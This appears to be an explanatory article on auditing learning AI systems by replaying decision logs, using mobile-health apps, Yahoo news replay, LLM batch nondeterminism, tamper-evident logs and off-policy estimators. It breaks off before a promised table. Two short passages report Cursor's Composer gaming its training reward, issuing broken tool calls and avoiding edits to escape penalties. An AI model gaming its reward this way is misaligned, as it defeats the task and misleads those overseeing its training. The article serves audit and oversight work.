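# Replaying past decisions to audit AI systems that learn

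## What replaying past decisions means and which questions it can answer

In a replay audit, the auditor takes the stored record of an AI system's decisions, reruns it with something changed (the rule behind the decisions, an input, or a piece of the data the system learned from), and compares the result with what happened. Researchers at Microsoft were using this method on Bing's advertisements by 2012. It matters most for systems that keep learning after release, because the version that made a decision may no longer exist by the time someone disputes the decision.

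Here, an adaptive system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because it learns from new data, often data that its own decisions produced. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes "adaptiveness" as an optional feature. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system may give different results for the same inputs after it adapts. The change can be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and ships a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, about nineteen new versions could ship between an edit on Monday and a user's complaint about it on Friday.

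### A walking-prompt app

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more, and it is simple enough to show every part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four deployments of the app and a fifth in preparation. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) sets out the design of the second, a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, roughly two and a half hours apart, the app either suggests walking or sends nothing. Its inputs include the person's location, recent step counts, the temperature and how much the person uses the app. It then counts the person's steps over the next half hour, and each night it updates its estimate of when prompts help that person.

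The decision rule is the mapping from what the system sees to the probability of each action. The technical literature calls it a policy. In HeartSteps the rule never outputs a plain yes or no. It computes

p = Pr[ f(s)·β > η(x) ], held between 0.1 and 0.8,

where f(s) stands for the relevant inputs, β for the effects of a prompt under those inputs (uncertain, with a mean and spread that last night's update fixed), and η(x) for the walking that a prompt now is likely to cost later by wearing the person out. The app then tosses a coin weighted by p. That p is the action probability, the chance the system gave to an action at the moment of choice; statisticians also call it the propensity. The limits of 0.1 and 0.8 keep the app exploring, and they keep its data usable for later analysis.

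A decision log records what the system saw, what it did, the probability with which it chose that action, and what followed. An entry might show that at 5.40 pm on Tuesday, when the user was at home and it was 14 °C, the system sent a prompt that it had a 0.55 probability of sending, and the user then took 640 steps. The probability is the easiest of these to leave out and among the hardest to recover. For the first HeartSteps trial, Liao and colleagues give the probability of a tailored activity suggestion as 0.30, while Gazi and colleagues give the probability of "some type of activity suggestion" as 0.60. The two figures may well refer to different kinds of prompt, but an analyst who had only the papers could easily pick the wrong one.

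The x in the formula is a running "dosage" of recent prompts. At each decision point, the app multiplies the old value by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision point. A single prompt still contributes about 60 per cent of its original weight two days later. The app's past decisions are therefore among the inputs to its present ones, which complicates nearly everything an auditor might want to do with the log.

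### Counterfactuals and confounding

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold, such as "If the app had sent nothing on Tuesday, the person would have walked 400 steps." Engineers ask how a system will perform if a new model replaces the old one. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) ask instead how the system would have performed if the new model had been in place while the data were being collected. Existing records can sometimes answer this second question, whereas the first requires a new experiment.

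The most common source of error is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the action and the outcome, so a simple comparison attributes the factor's effect to the action. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83 per cent. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69 per cent). The less invasive procedure had a higher overall success rate because doctors had mostly used it for small stones, which are easier to treat.

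Learning systems routinely produce this kind of confounding. If the app comes to send most of its prompts on mild evenings at home, when the person tends to walk anyway, steps after a prompt will exceed steps after silence even if the prompts do nothing. The coin toss solves this problem because, among entries with the same inputs and the same action probability, only chance determined whether the app sent a prompt. Without randomisation, the analyst has to hope that the log contains every factor that matters, and it may not. In Bing's data, people clicked more on the second advertisement when the system rated the first one highly, but the pattern reversed once the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's rating. The likely common cause was what the searcher wanted, which logs don't record.

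### Four questions that sound alike

Someone who proposes to "replay the log" may be trying to answer any of four questions, and a record good enough to answer one can be useless for another.

*Can the auditor reproduce the recorded decisions?* For the app, this means feeding Tuesday's inputs into the rule as it stood after Monday night's update and getting the same probability, 0.55. Besides the log, the auditor needs the code and the app's starting assumptions. Reproducing the prompt itself, as well as its probability, also requires the random draw. The nightly update is a fixed calculation on the person's whole history, so an auditor can rebuild Monday's version of the rule too, but only with the old action probabilities, because the update formula uses them. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) found in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* that few learning systems fully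 supported this kind of rerun. On Microsoft's MSN news site, their team correctly traced the cause of a faulty model only once they could reproduce its runs in full. A successful reproduction shows that the record and the code agree, but not whether the decisions were good.

*What would another version have decided on the same inputs?* To answer this, the auditor needs only the alternative rule and a log that contains the inputs it uses. Some inputs may be missing. For example, the second HeartSteps rule uses a measure of how much people open the app, which the first trial did not collect. If the log has the inputs, the comparison is mechanical. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) considers a rule that sends a prompt only when the person is at home or at work. In the first trial, people were in one of those places at about 44 per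 cent of the moments when the app could have sent a prompt. An auditor can therefore calculate, without knowing anything about walking, that this rule and one that always sends a prompt would make different decisions at the other 56 per cent.

Because the rerun uses the same inputs, it shows the alternative's decisions only in situations that the original rule helped to create. If an always-send rule had been running from the first day, the dosage figure could have been close to its ceiling of 20 by the third week, where the log might show 6.

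*What results would those decisions have had?* This is much harder to answer, because the log holds an outcome only for the action the system took. It shows that the user took 640 steps after Tuesday's prompt, but not how many they would have taken without it. Bottou and colleagues give the general condition: rerunning the data is enough when the analyst knows every link between what is changed and what is measured. An image classifier meets this condition, since the analyst can run a new classifier on old labelled pictures and count the errors. In the app, one link is how a person responds, which the analyst doesn't fully know. Bottou and colleagues make the same point about web users. The auditor must therefore estimate the missing outcomes, which requires the action probabilities and a log in which the alternative's choices had a real chance of occurring. This is called off-policy evaluation.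 The 2019 HeartSteps analysis used it to evaluate the home-or-work rule, along with a rule that never sends a prompt and one that always does.

*Which past data or inputs made the system change?* Suppose the app's evening probability stood at 0.3 in the second week and 0.7 in the fifth. To test whether certain data caused the change, the auditor runs the learning again without them, which requires the update procedure and the state of the system before those data arrived. In one such case, Cursor's Composer began to issue broken tool calls (malformed requests to read a file or run a command) on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues found that they had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so broken calls were never penalized. They fixed this by putting those examples back as failures. An auditor who only removed items from the training set would not have found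 the cause, because the problem was missing data.

### What makes a question complete

Questions about the causes of learning stay ambiguous even after all this. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that papers on the subject often differ because they study different counterfactuals in similar language, and that a method is not fully specified until it fixes three things: what is altered, what happens to the data that came afterwards, and what the analyst measures at the end. None of them settles the others. Applied to the app, they give questions like these:

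| What is altered | Later data | What is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's prompt, left out of the nightly learning | As recorded | Chance of a prompt on Wednesday morning |
| Tuesday's prompt, left out of the nightly learning | As recorded | Chance of a prompt on day 90 |
| Tuesday's prompt, left out of the nightly learning | Gathered anew by the altered app | Chance of a prompt on day 90 |
| The rule: send only at home or work | Gathered anew under that rule | Average steps over the trial |

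"Remove Tuesday's prompt" is too ambiguous to describe the alteration. It could mean that the app sent the prompt but learned nothing from it, which is how Rege defines removal, or that the app never sent it, in which case the dosage figure also drops and the 640 steps become unknown. An alteration also doesn't have to be a removal. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audits AI agents that store the scores of earlier attempts and consult them later. It keeps every record and changes one relationship at a time: which score belongs to which action, where a record sits in the list, or what name an action carries. One experiment used five pairs of memory programs trained to favour the action with the highest total score. In each pair, one program added up the scores and the other read the records in sequence. The two made identical choices on the original history and with an empty memory,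 so switching the memory on and off could not have told them apart. Moving intact records to new positions left the totals unchanged and never affected the choices of the program that added up scores, but it changed between 54 and 80 per cent of the choices of the program that read the records in sequence.

The choice people most often leave unstated is how to treat later data. In fixed-log replay, the auditor reruns the altered learner on the recorded data and keeps everything after the alteration as it happened. In recollection, the altered learner makes its own later decisions and gathers new data from them. The two methods agree on Wednesday's first decision because the app learns only at night, so the data they use are still the same. After that they can differ, because a changed probability leads to different prompts, which lead to different steps for the next update to learn from.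 The two methods are equivalent for a system that learns from a fixed dataset. Rege proves that for an adaptive system, fixed-log replay can even get the direction of an influence wrong.

Recollection is usually the more interesting of the two, but nobody can carry it out for past events, because a participant cannot live through last spring again. The auditor has to run a new trial, reweight the old data or simulate the person instead. Liao and colleagues built a simulator from the first trial's data to tune the second version of the app. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) goes further and first trains a model of everyday activity on roughly 1,500 people with fitness trackers, because each HeartSteps deployment is small. An auditor may also assume that people's reactions stay as they were, which makes for a legitimate question with a narrower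 answer. Bottou and colleagues make this assumption openly when they ask how Bing would have performed under other settings "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

A changed decision and a worse result are different findings, so Xu and colleagues report them separately. In the app, the auditor might measure the probability of a prompt, the estimated effect of prompts, or steps walked. The wrong measure can hide the problem. At one stage, Composer's training rewarded it partly on the edits it made, and the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Anyone who measured only the penalties for bad edits would have missed this. Cursor's engineers noticed because they also tracked how often the model edited.

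### Experience replay is something else

Machine-learning papers use "replay" mostly for a training technique. In experience replay, a learning system stores its recent experience and trains on it repeatedly. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as keeping the last million steps and drawing from them at random. Developers of language models also use replay. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store a model's individual attempts at mathematics problems for reuse, whereas the standard method discards each attempt after one update. They remove old attempts because the model soon changes too much for them to be useful.

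Experience replay is meant to produce a better or cheaper system, so discarding old records does no harm there, but the old records are the ones an auditor needs most. When the system under audit trains by experience replay, its state includes the contents of its replay store and the random draws from it, and an auditor needs both to rerun the learning.

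## Recording decisions so that they can be rerun

During one HeartSteps deployment, recent step counts sometimes reached the server too late for the next decision, so the app filled the gaps with estimates. It never logged these estimates, and it overwrote them when the true counts arrived. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, report that nobody can now reconstruct the data the algorithm used for those decisions. The corrected data describe people's walking more accurately, but an auditor can't use them to rerun the decisions.

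### What a log has to hold

Ghosh and colleagues draw on HeartSteps and two similar apps: Oralytics, which prompts people to brush their teeth, and MiWaves, which helps young adults cut down on cannabis. They conclude that a log should hold every input, output, model state and update, along with every source of randomness. They also want developers to define fallbacks, preset substitutes that take over when something fails. Without fallbacks, staff may improvise and leave no record. The table shows what an auditor cannot find out when each field is missing.

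| Missing field | What the auditor can no longer find out |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the system saw them, including estimates | Whether the rule really produces the recorded decision, and what another version would have decided on the same information |
| Action probability | What results another rule would have had |
| Random seed or draw | Whether chance alone explains why the system sent this prompt |
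| Version of the decision rule, with its learned values | Which version made the decision |
| Data used in each update | Which past data made the system change |
| Code and library versions | Whether new behaviour came from learning or from a programmer |
| Fallbacks and human overrides | Whether the rule made the decision at all |
| What reached the person, what followed, and when | What effect the decision had |

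An auditor who has the inputs, the rule and the code can usually recompute the action probability, but the Oralytics team stored it anyway. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that a bug or an operating-system update can force a code change halfway through a trial, and the old probabilities may then be hard to recover. MiWaves needed such a change when its developers found, during the study, that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They gave the corrected code a new version number. Without that number, an auditor might mistake a change in prompts caused by the fix for something the app had learned.

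Other changes do not appear in the log. For example, the maker of a fitness tracker can change how the device counts steps without telling anyone, and the log will contain only the new counts. Operators have to keep all these fields for as long as the law requires (a later section gives the periods). For language models, the log must also include whatever their tools returned.

### The Oralytics trial

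The first full Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people at risk of dental disease, each taking part for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm set the probability of a prompt from the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it updated its rule using all participants' data. An auditor who wants to explain one person's prompt in week six therefore needs everyone's records up to that point.

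Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues report that the system stored the inputs, actions, action probabilities and rewards (the scores it learned from), the raw sensor data used to calculate those rewards, the seeds for its random processes, and every code change and algorithm version.

One safety feature complicated the record. Each morning, the server drew up a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so that phones would have one to follow if the server failed. It used current inputs for the first day's decisions. For the following two weeks, it reused the latest brushing figure and assumed that the person hadn't opened the app, and for all later days it used a fixed probability of 0.5. A phone downloaded the newest schedule only when its owner opened the app. The probability behind a prompt therefore depends on which morning's schedule the phone was using that day, so the log has to record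 that too.

The team sorted possible faults into three levels of severity:

- Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data. Examples are an unreasonable number of prompts or a database that fails to save.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, while a fallback keeps the app running.
- Green faults are ones that analysts must know about later, and they do damage only if nobody documents them.

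A yellow fault appeared as more people joined. The algorithm requested data on app use more times per minute than the main controller, the program connecting the parts of the system, allowed. The controller returned an empty response, so the algorithm couldn't build one participant's inputs. An automatic check alerted the engineers, who switched to a more efficient way of making the requests. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) also report in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that the fallback stored the affected records but left them out of the weekly learning. An auditor who reran the update on everything in the database would therefore get a different rule from the one the app used, unless the log marked the skipped records.

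In the second fault, the algorithm worked correctly, but the controller timed out before all the schedules arrived and sent blank ones to some phones. Clinical staff noticed on their dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day and recorded which people and decision times it had affected. The team classed it as green, which seems too lenient, since a blank schedule meant no prompts. This fault is also the more dangerous of the two for an audit, because rerunning the algorithm would reproduce its choices, including prompts that no phone ever showed. An analyst who trusted those entries would count ordinary brushing as a response to those prompts.

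Later papers on the trial differ in how many participants' data they treat as usable. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, dropped seven of the 79 participants because an engineering fault had saved their data incorrectly. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) started from the remaining 72 and excluded one person with too few usable brushing times and three whose stated brushing times, between midnight and 4 am, had corrupted their data. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, excluded ten of the original 79 because synchronisation faults had delivered messages outside the 70 days. The three papers therefore used 72, 68 and 69 participants, and an auditor would need the list of exclusions to compare their results. The table of faults that Trella, Zhang and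 colleagues published also contains errors, dating several faults to late 2024, months after the trial ended.

Gullapalli and colleagues also show why logs should record exact times. They found 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a prompt and some brushing, and in 47.6 per cent of them the brushing came first. If the log had recorded only "prompt sent, teeth brushed" for each half-day, those prompts would have appeared to cause brushing that had already happened. In the follow-up trial, the probability of sending a prompt is fixed at 0.5, but a learning model chooses the time, so the log must also include each version of that model.

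### The reproduction test

The way to find out whether a log is complete is to rerun decisions from it. Ghosh and colleagues recommend doing this before launch, while missing fields are still easy to add, and again afterwards. A full test has five steps:

1. Restore the system as it stood just before the decision: the code, the libraries, the learned values and any stored memory.
2. Feed in the recorded inputs and seed, and run the decision twice. If the two reruns differ from each other, the system has some randomness that the log doesn't capture.
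3. Compare the probabilities first and the actions second. An action can match by luck even when the probability is wrong.
4. Rerun each learning update on the data it used, and compare the new learned values with the stored ones.
5. Trace every mismatch to a cause, and report the ones that remain unexplained.

If the seeds are missing, the auditor can still check the actions as a group. Over 100 independent decisions, each with a 0.55 probability of sending a prompt, the system should have sent about 55 prompts, give or take roughly five. A total of 80 would mean that something other than the recorded probabilities influenced the decisions.

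The fourth step can be done in two ways, and both are worth doing. Starting each update from the values stored after the previous update shows exactly where a discrepancy enters. Running all the updates in sequence from the first day, without using the stored values, shows whether the log alone is enough to rebuild the system.

Ghosh and colleagues say that the Oralytics and MiWaves teams rebuilt the learned values after each update and matched them against the logs. They give no figures for how close the match was, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

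The two trials also give examples of mismatches with ordinary explanations. MiWaves once ran out of memory during its daily update and carried on with the previous day's values. An auditor who assumed that every update had succeeded would find mismatched probabilities for the whole next day, but the timestamp of the last successful update explains them. On the first day of the same trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change on to the algorithm, and some people then got treatments meant for others. Rerunning participant A's inputs would not reproduce A's treatment, because the algorithm had chosen it for participant B. The Oralytics algorithm lost contact with its database three times and fell back on a probability of 0.5. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues were still looking for the cause when they wrote their report.

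### When identical inputs give different outputs

Some mismatches remain even when the log has every field in the table. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small number. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

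This hardly matters for a rule like the one in HeartSteps. If a probability shifts from 0.55 to 0.5500001, the action changes only when the random draw falls between those two numbers. Language models are more sensitive because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A single changed token can therefore alter the rest of the answer.

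The order of addition changes because services process several users' requests together in a batch. Graphics processors divide up their sums according to the size of the input, so a request can produce slightly different numbers depending on how many others share its batch (*LLM-42*, 2026). Horace He and colleagues gave this explanation in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, and concluded that varying load is the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from run-to-run variation, in which even the same request in the same batch gives different results. The main cause of run-to-run variation is uncommon in modern language models.

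Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a model alone, then alone again, then in a batch. The two solo runs always agreed, so an auditor who only repeated a decision under the same conditions would have missed the differences that appeared in batches. In batches of 32, a small Qwen model changed its preferred token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent), always where its top two candidates had almost equal scores. These changes add up over a long answer. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, the solo and batched answers differed at some point in 53.8 per cent of cases.

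The effect can also disappear at some text lengths. With texts of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes tested changed the scores, but with 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed them at about 54 per cent of steps. An auditor who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

A model's accuracy can vary widely with the hardware and batch size, even when it always chooses the highest-scoring token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on that test and nearly disappeared on others.

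Operators can prevent most of this by planning ahead. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a fixed seed controls only the random choice of tokens, so a reproducible service also needs calculations that don't depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving program SGLang that provides them. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that the EigenAI service, which was built for verifiable results, produced identical outputs in all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of processor. It also reports small deviations between different types, so the log should name the hardware as well. These measures don't help with decisions that an ordinary service has already made, unless its log also describes the batch each request was in.

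When exact reproduction fails, the auditor can check whether the restored system would plausibly have produced the recorded output. If the log includes the seed, the method in *DiFR* (2025) compares each recorded token with the prediction of a trusted reference copy that uses the same seed. The seed leaves few valid choices at each step, so rounding errors cause only occasional disagreements, while a different model causes many. Within 300 tokens, the method detected almost perfectly when someone had substituted a version of the model with its numbers compressed to 4 bits.

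Without the seed, the auditor has to compare distributions of outcomes over many runs. Suppose a restored customer-service model grants a refund in 62 of 100 reruns, and a version trained without one piece of data grants it in 48. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the auditor pools the 200 results, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and records the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. About one split in fifteen gives a gap of 14 or more, so 100 runs of each version are too few to rule out chance. Both versions should run under the same mix of hardware and batch sizes, or the comparison will also reflect those differences. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend repeated runs with error bars over a single run.

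### Hindsight leakage

A replay can also go wrong through hindsight leakage, which occurs when it uses information that arrived after the original decision. Rerunning the HeartSteps decisions with the corrected step counts would have this problem. A replay of Oralytics could have it too, because the toothbrush uploaded its data only when its owner put it on the charger. A record of Monday evening's brushing might not have reached the algorithm by Tuesday morning. Each record therefore needs to include both when the event happened and when the system received the data.

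In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference such leakage can make in search systems that look for tables and texts and keep a memory of earlier searches. To test how well such a system worked in March, an evaluator will usually restore the March collection of documents. But if the memory comes from the whole year's log, the system can draw on searches from June.

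The study replayed the same searches under several conditions. The most important were no memory, a memory of earlier searches only, and a memory of both earlier and later searches. The documents, the search method and the maximum number of memory entries (32) stayed the same across these conditions. The main experiment covered three collections, two orders of arrival, two search methods and five random seeds, and produced 216,000 results.

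Several checks guarded against errors in the replay itself. The program rejected any run meant to be historical if it used even one later entry, and it prevented each search from finding its own stored result. The team also built a memory the careless way, from the full log, and confirmed that it gave exactly the same scores as the condition that was deliberately given access to later searches.

Including later searches in the system's memory raised the share of relevant items in the top 100 results by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points across all 12 combinations of collection, order and search method. More seriously, with only earlier searches in memory, the share was 6.57 to 14.37 points lower than with no memory at all, and the leak from later searches hid a third to a half of that loss. A developer relying on the leaky replay might therefore have kept a memory that made the results worse.

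To address the objection that a bad memory makes a poor test, the team also simulated a helpful memory that learned from users' clicks. In that simulation, the leak exaggerated the benefit by a further 4.11 to 9.58 points. Most of the experiments used artificial orders of arrival, but a smaller one with real timestamps showed a gain of 2.72 points. These figures apply to two simple kinds of memory and may not carry over to other systems. Later information can also, in principle, lower a score, so the leak may not always inflate results.

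Zhou and colleagues advise rebuilding the memory from the original log when a check fails, because deleting the affected results changes which searches the evaluation covers. Their check is limited for adaptive systems because it can inspect individual memory entries but not what a model has absorbed into its learned values. The date on a saved model shows only when it was saved, so the auditor needs the list of data behind every update to establish which information could have influenced it.

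### Tamper-evident logs

Cryptographic hashes can reduce the auditor's need to trust that nobody altered the log. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

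hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes Tuesday's probability from 0.55 to 0.15, Tuesday's fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match the record. But an operator who holds the only copy can recalculate the whole chain after making the change. The operator therefore has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. Changing earlier entries or deleting them from the end of the record will then produce a conflict with the deposited fingerprint. Entries added since the last deposit can still be changed undetected, so daily deposits protect more entries than monthly ones.

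An advance commitment fixes a decision rule and random seed before their consequences are known. On Sunday night, the operator could publish a fingerprint of the coming week's rule and seed while keeping both secret. At the end of the week the operator reveals them, and anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. The operator then can't respond to a complaint by swapping in a more defensible rule or picking a seed that makes a suspicious decision look like bad luck. The committed file should include a long random string; otherwise, an outsider could guess likely contents and test each guess against the fingerprint. A commitment doesn't stop the operator from trying thousands of seeds beforehand and committing to a convenient one. To prevent that, an outsider can supply a random number after the commitment, which the system combines with the seed.

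Some logs with hashes lack these protections. Zhou and colleagues attach hashes to their documents and results to catch accidental mix-ups, and say that these give no security against an adversary.

Even an intact hash chain shows only that an entry has not changed since the operator lodged its fingerprint. The entry may have been false when the system wrote it, and an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. In Oralytics, a hash chain on the algorithm's database would have preserved records of prompts that never appeared on anyone's phone. The staff discovered the blank schedules because they had a second record, the dashboard's count of prompts on the phones.

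## Estimating what a different decision rule would have achieved

Even a complete and accurate log records only the outcome of the action the system took in each decision. Off-policy evaluation estimates what the other actions would have led to, using similar cases in which the system took those actions by chance.

### Replay by matching

In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one news story at a time from a pool of about 20, and the company's researchers wanted to know how many clicks a new rule for picking the story would earn. For one group of visitors, the site picked the story uniformly at random, so every story in the pool had the same chance. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used that group's log as follows:

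1. Start with an empty history and a total of zero clicks.
2. Read the next visit in the log: what the system knew about the visitor, which story it showed, and whether the visitor clicked.
3. Give the new rule the visitor's details and the history so far, and see which story it picks.
4. If it picks the story that the visitor saw, add the visit to the history and any click to the total.
5. If it picks another story, throw the visit away and leave the history unchanged.
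6. Stop after a chosen number of matches, T, and divide the total by T.

The method is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) because Yahoo chose the logged stories at random. With K stories in the pool, the logged story matches the new rule's pick with probability 1/K, regardless of the visitor or what has happened before. The matches are therefore a random sample of all visits, and each records a real response to the story the new rule would have shown. If Yahoo had chosen stories to suit each visitor, confounding would have distorted the result.

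The same procedure can test a rule that learns, because the rule learns only from the visits in its history, and the data include the result of its choice at each of those visits. Li and colleagues prove that any history is exactly as probable in the replay as it would have been on the live site. The proof assumes that visits are independent. That is roughly true of news readers but false for HeartSteps, where one prompt can tire a person and make the next less effective.

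The method's main drawback is that it discards a fraction (K − 1)/K of the log, which is 95 per cent with 20 stories. At that rate, Yahoo's log of about 40 million visits over ten days would leave about 2 million matches.

A single replay of a learning rule can also mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of a rule that bases all its later choices on the first visitor. It is equally likely to pick the winning action every time or the losing one every time. Its average success rate is 0.5, but every run scores either 0 or 1, however long the log. Ordinary learning rules vary much less between runs. When the team replayed three of them 100 times each, on random halves of a day's log, the standard deviation of the click rate was about 2.4 per cent of its mean for one and under 1.5 per cent for the other two. An auditor can run the same check with little extra effort.

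The team also replayed the rule that was serving another group of live visitors, using the random log from the same ten days. The replay's daily click rates were very close to the live ones. To make the two comparable, the team counted one person's repeated views of a story as a single view, since live visitors kept seeing the same winning story.

They then tested three learning systems, which ran live on separate groups of visitors. The first showed the most popular story overall, the second showed the most popular story within each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third predicted clicks from each visitor's details. Unlogged business rules sometimes forced a story onto the page, so the live and replayed click rates couldn't match exactly. They therefore divided the replayed rate by the live rate for each system and day, and checked whether this ratio was the same across systems. A slope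 of 1 between two systems' ratios would mean that the business rules distorted both equally. The slope was 1.019 for the first and second systems, over 16 days, and 1.113 for the first and third, over 18 days.

Li and colleagues conclude that the replay compares systems reliably. The second slope is a reason for some caution, because a distortion that differs by a tenth between two systems could hide a real difference of that size or create a false one. In a follow-up paper, *An Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Generalized Linear Models*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2012) recommended the method as standard practice for comparing such algorithms.

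### A log of 1,000 decisions

Few operators will let a system act uniformly at random. Suppose instead that an app prompted active users with probability 0.8 and inactive users with probability 0.1, and recorded a success whenever the user then went for a walk.

| Users | Decisions | Chance of a prompt | Prompts sent | Successes after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 200 |
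| Inactive | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

An auditor wants to know how often a rule that always prompts would have succeeded. Of the 450 prompts the system sent, 205 succeeded, a rate of 0.456. This rate is far too high an estimate for the new rule, because eight in nine of those prompts went to active users, who account for only half of the decisions. Prompts work on half of the active users and a tenth of the inactive ones, so always prompting would have succeeded in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 of cases.

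Matching can reach the right answer if the auditor first randomly discards some of the over-represented cases, an extension that Li and colleagues mention for logs with unequal probabilities. Here the auditor would keep each prompt with a probability of 0.1 divided by its action probability. That keeps one in eight of the active users' prompts and all of the inactive users' prompts, or about 50 of each. These 100 prompts contain 25 + 5 = 30 successes, which gives the correct rate of 0.30, but the auditor loses about 350 useful outcomes.

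Weighting uses all of them. The importance weight is the alternative rule's probability of the logged action divided by the logging rule's probability of it. A prompt to an active user gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A prompt to an inactive user gets 1/0.1 = 10, because it has to represent ten inactive users, nine of whom received nothing. Decisions without a prompt get a weight of 0, since the alternative rule would never have made them. The estimate is

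(200 × 1.25 + 5 × 10) / 1,000 = (250 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.30.

The large weights make this estimate less certain than 450 matching rows would suggest. One more success among the inactive users would raise it by a full percentage point, while one more among the active users would raise it by an eighth of a point. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, use as a warning sign in their work on Meta's advertising system:

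effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, this is 1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 50 × 10²) = 1,000,000 / 5,625, or about 178, so the 450 matching rows give about as much information as 178 equally weighted rows. The formula is only a guide because it uses the weights but not the outcomes. Inactive users nearly always fail to respond, so their outcomes vary less than most, and the weighted estimate is about as precise as a live test with 290 decisions. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.35.

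### Four estimators and what each one needs

In the formulas below, n is the number of decisions in the log. For decision i, xᵢ stands for the inputs, aᵢ for the action, rᵢ for the outcome and wᵢ for the importance weight. Given inputs x, the alternative rule takes action a with probability π(a | x), and a statistical model predicts that action a will have outcome q(x, a).

**Inverse-probability weighting** averages the weighted outcomes, as in the example:

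V = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

It needs correct action probabilities and overlap, but no knowledge of how people respond.

**Self-normalised weighting** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of decisions:

V = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Self-normalized weighting has the same requirements as plain weighting. Its estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, which plain weighting doesn't guarantee, but it has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

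**The outcome model**, also called the direct method, replaces the missing outcomes with predictions:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a)

A model that predicts the outcome of each action can be used without action probabilities, but its predictions must be accurate for the actions the alternative rule would take, including those that are rare in the log.

**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct its errors on the logged actions:

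V = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

It works if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. The table shows what happens to the 1,000-decision example under two faults. In one, the outcome model leaves out whether users are active, so it predicts 0.456 for every prompt. In the other, the log wrongly gives every prompt a probability of 0.5, so every prompt gets a weight of 2.

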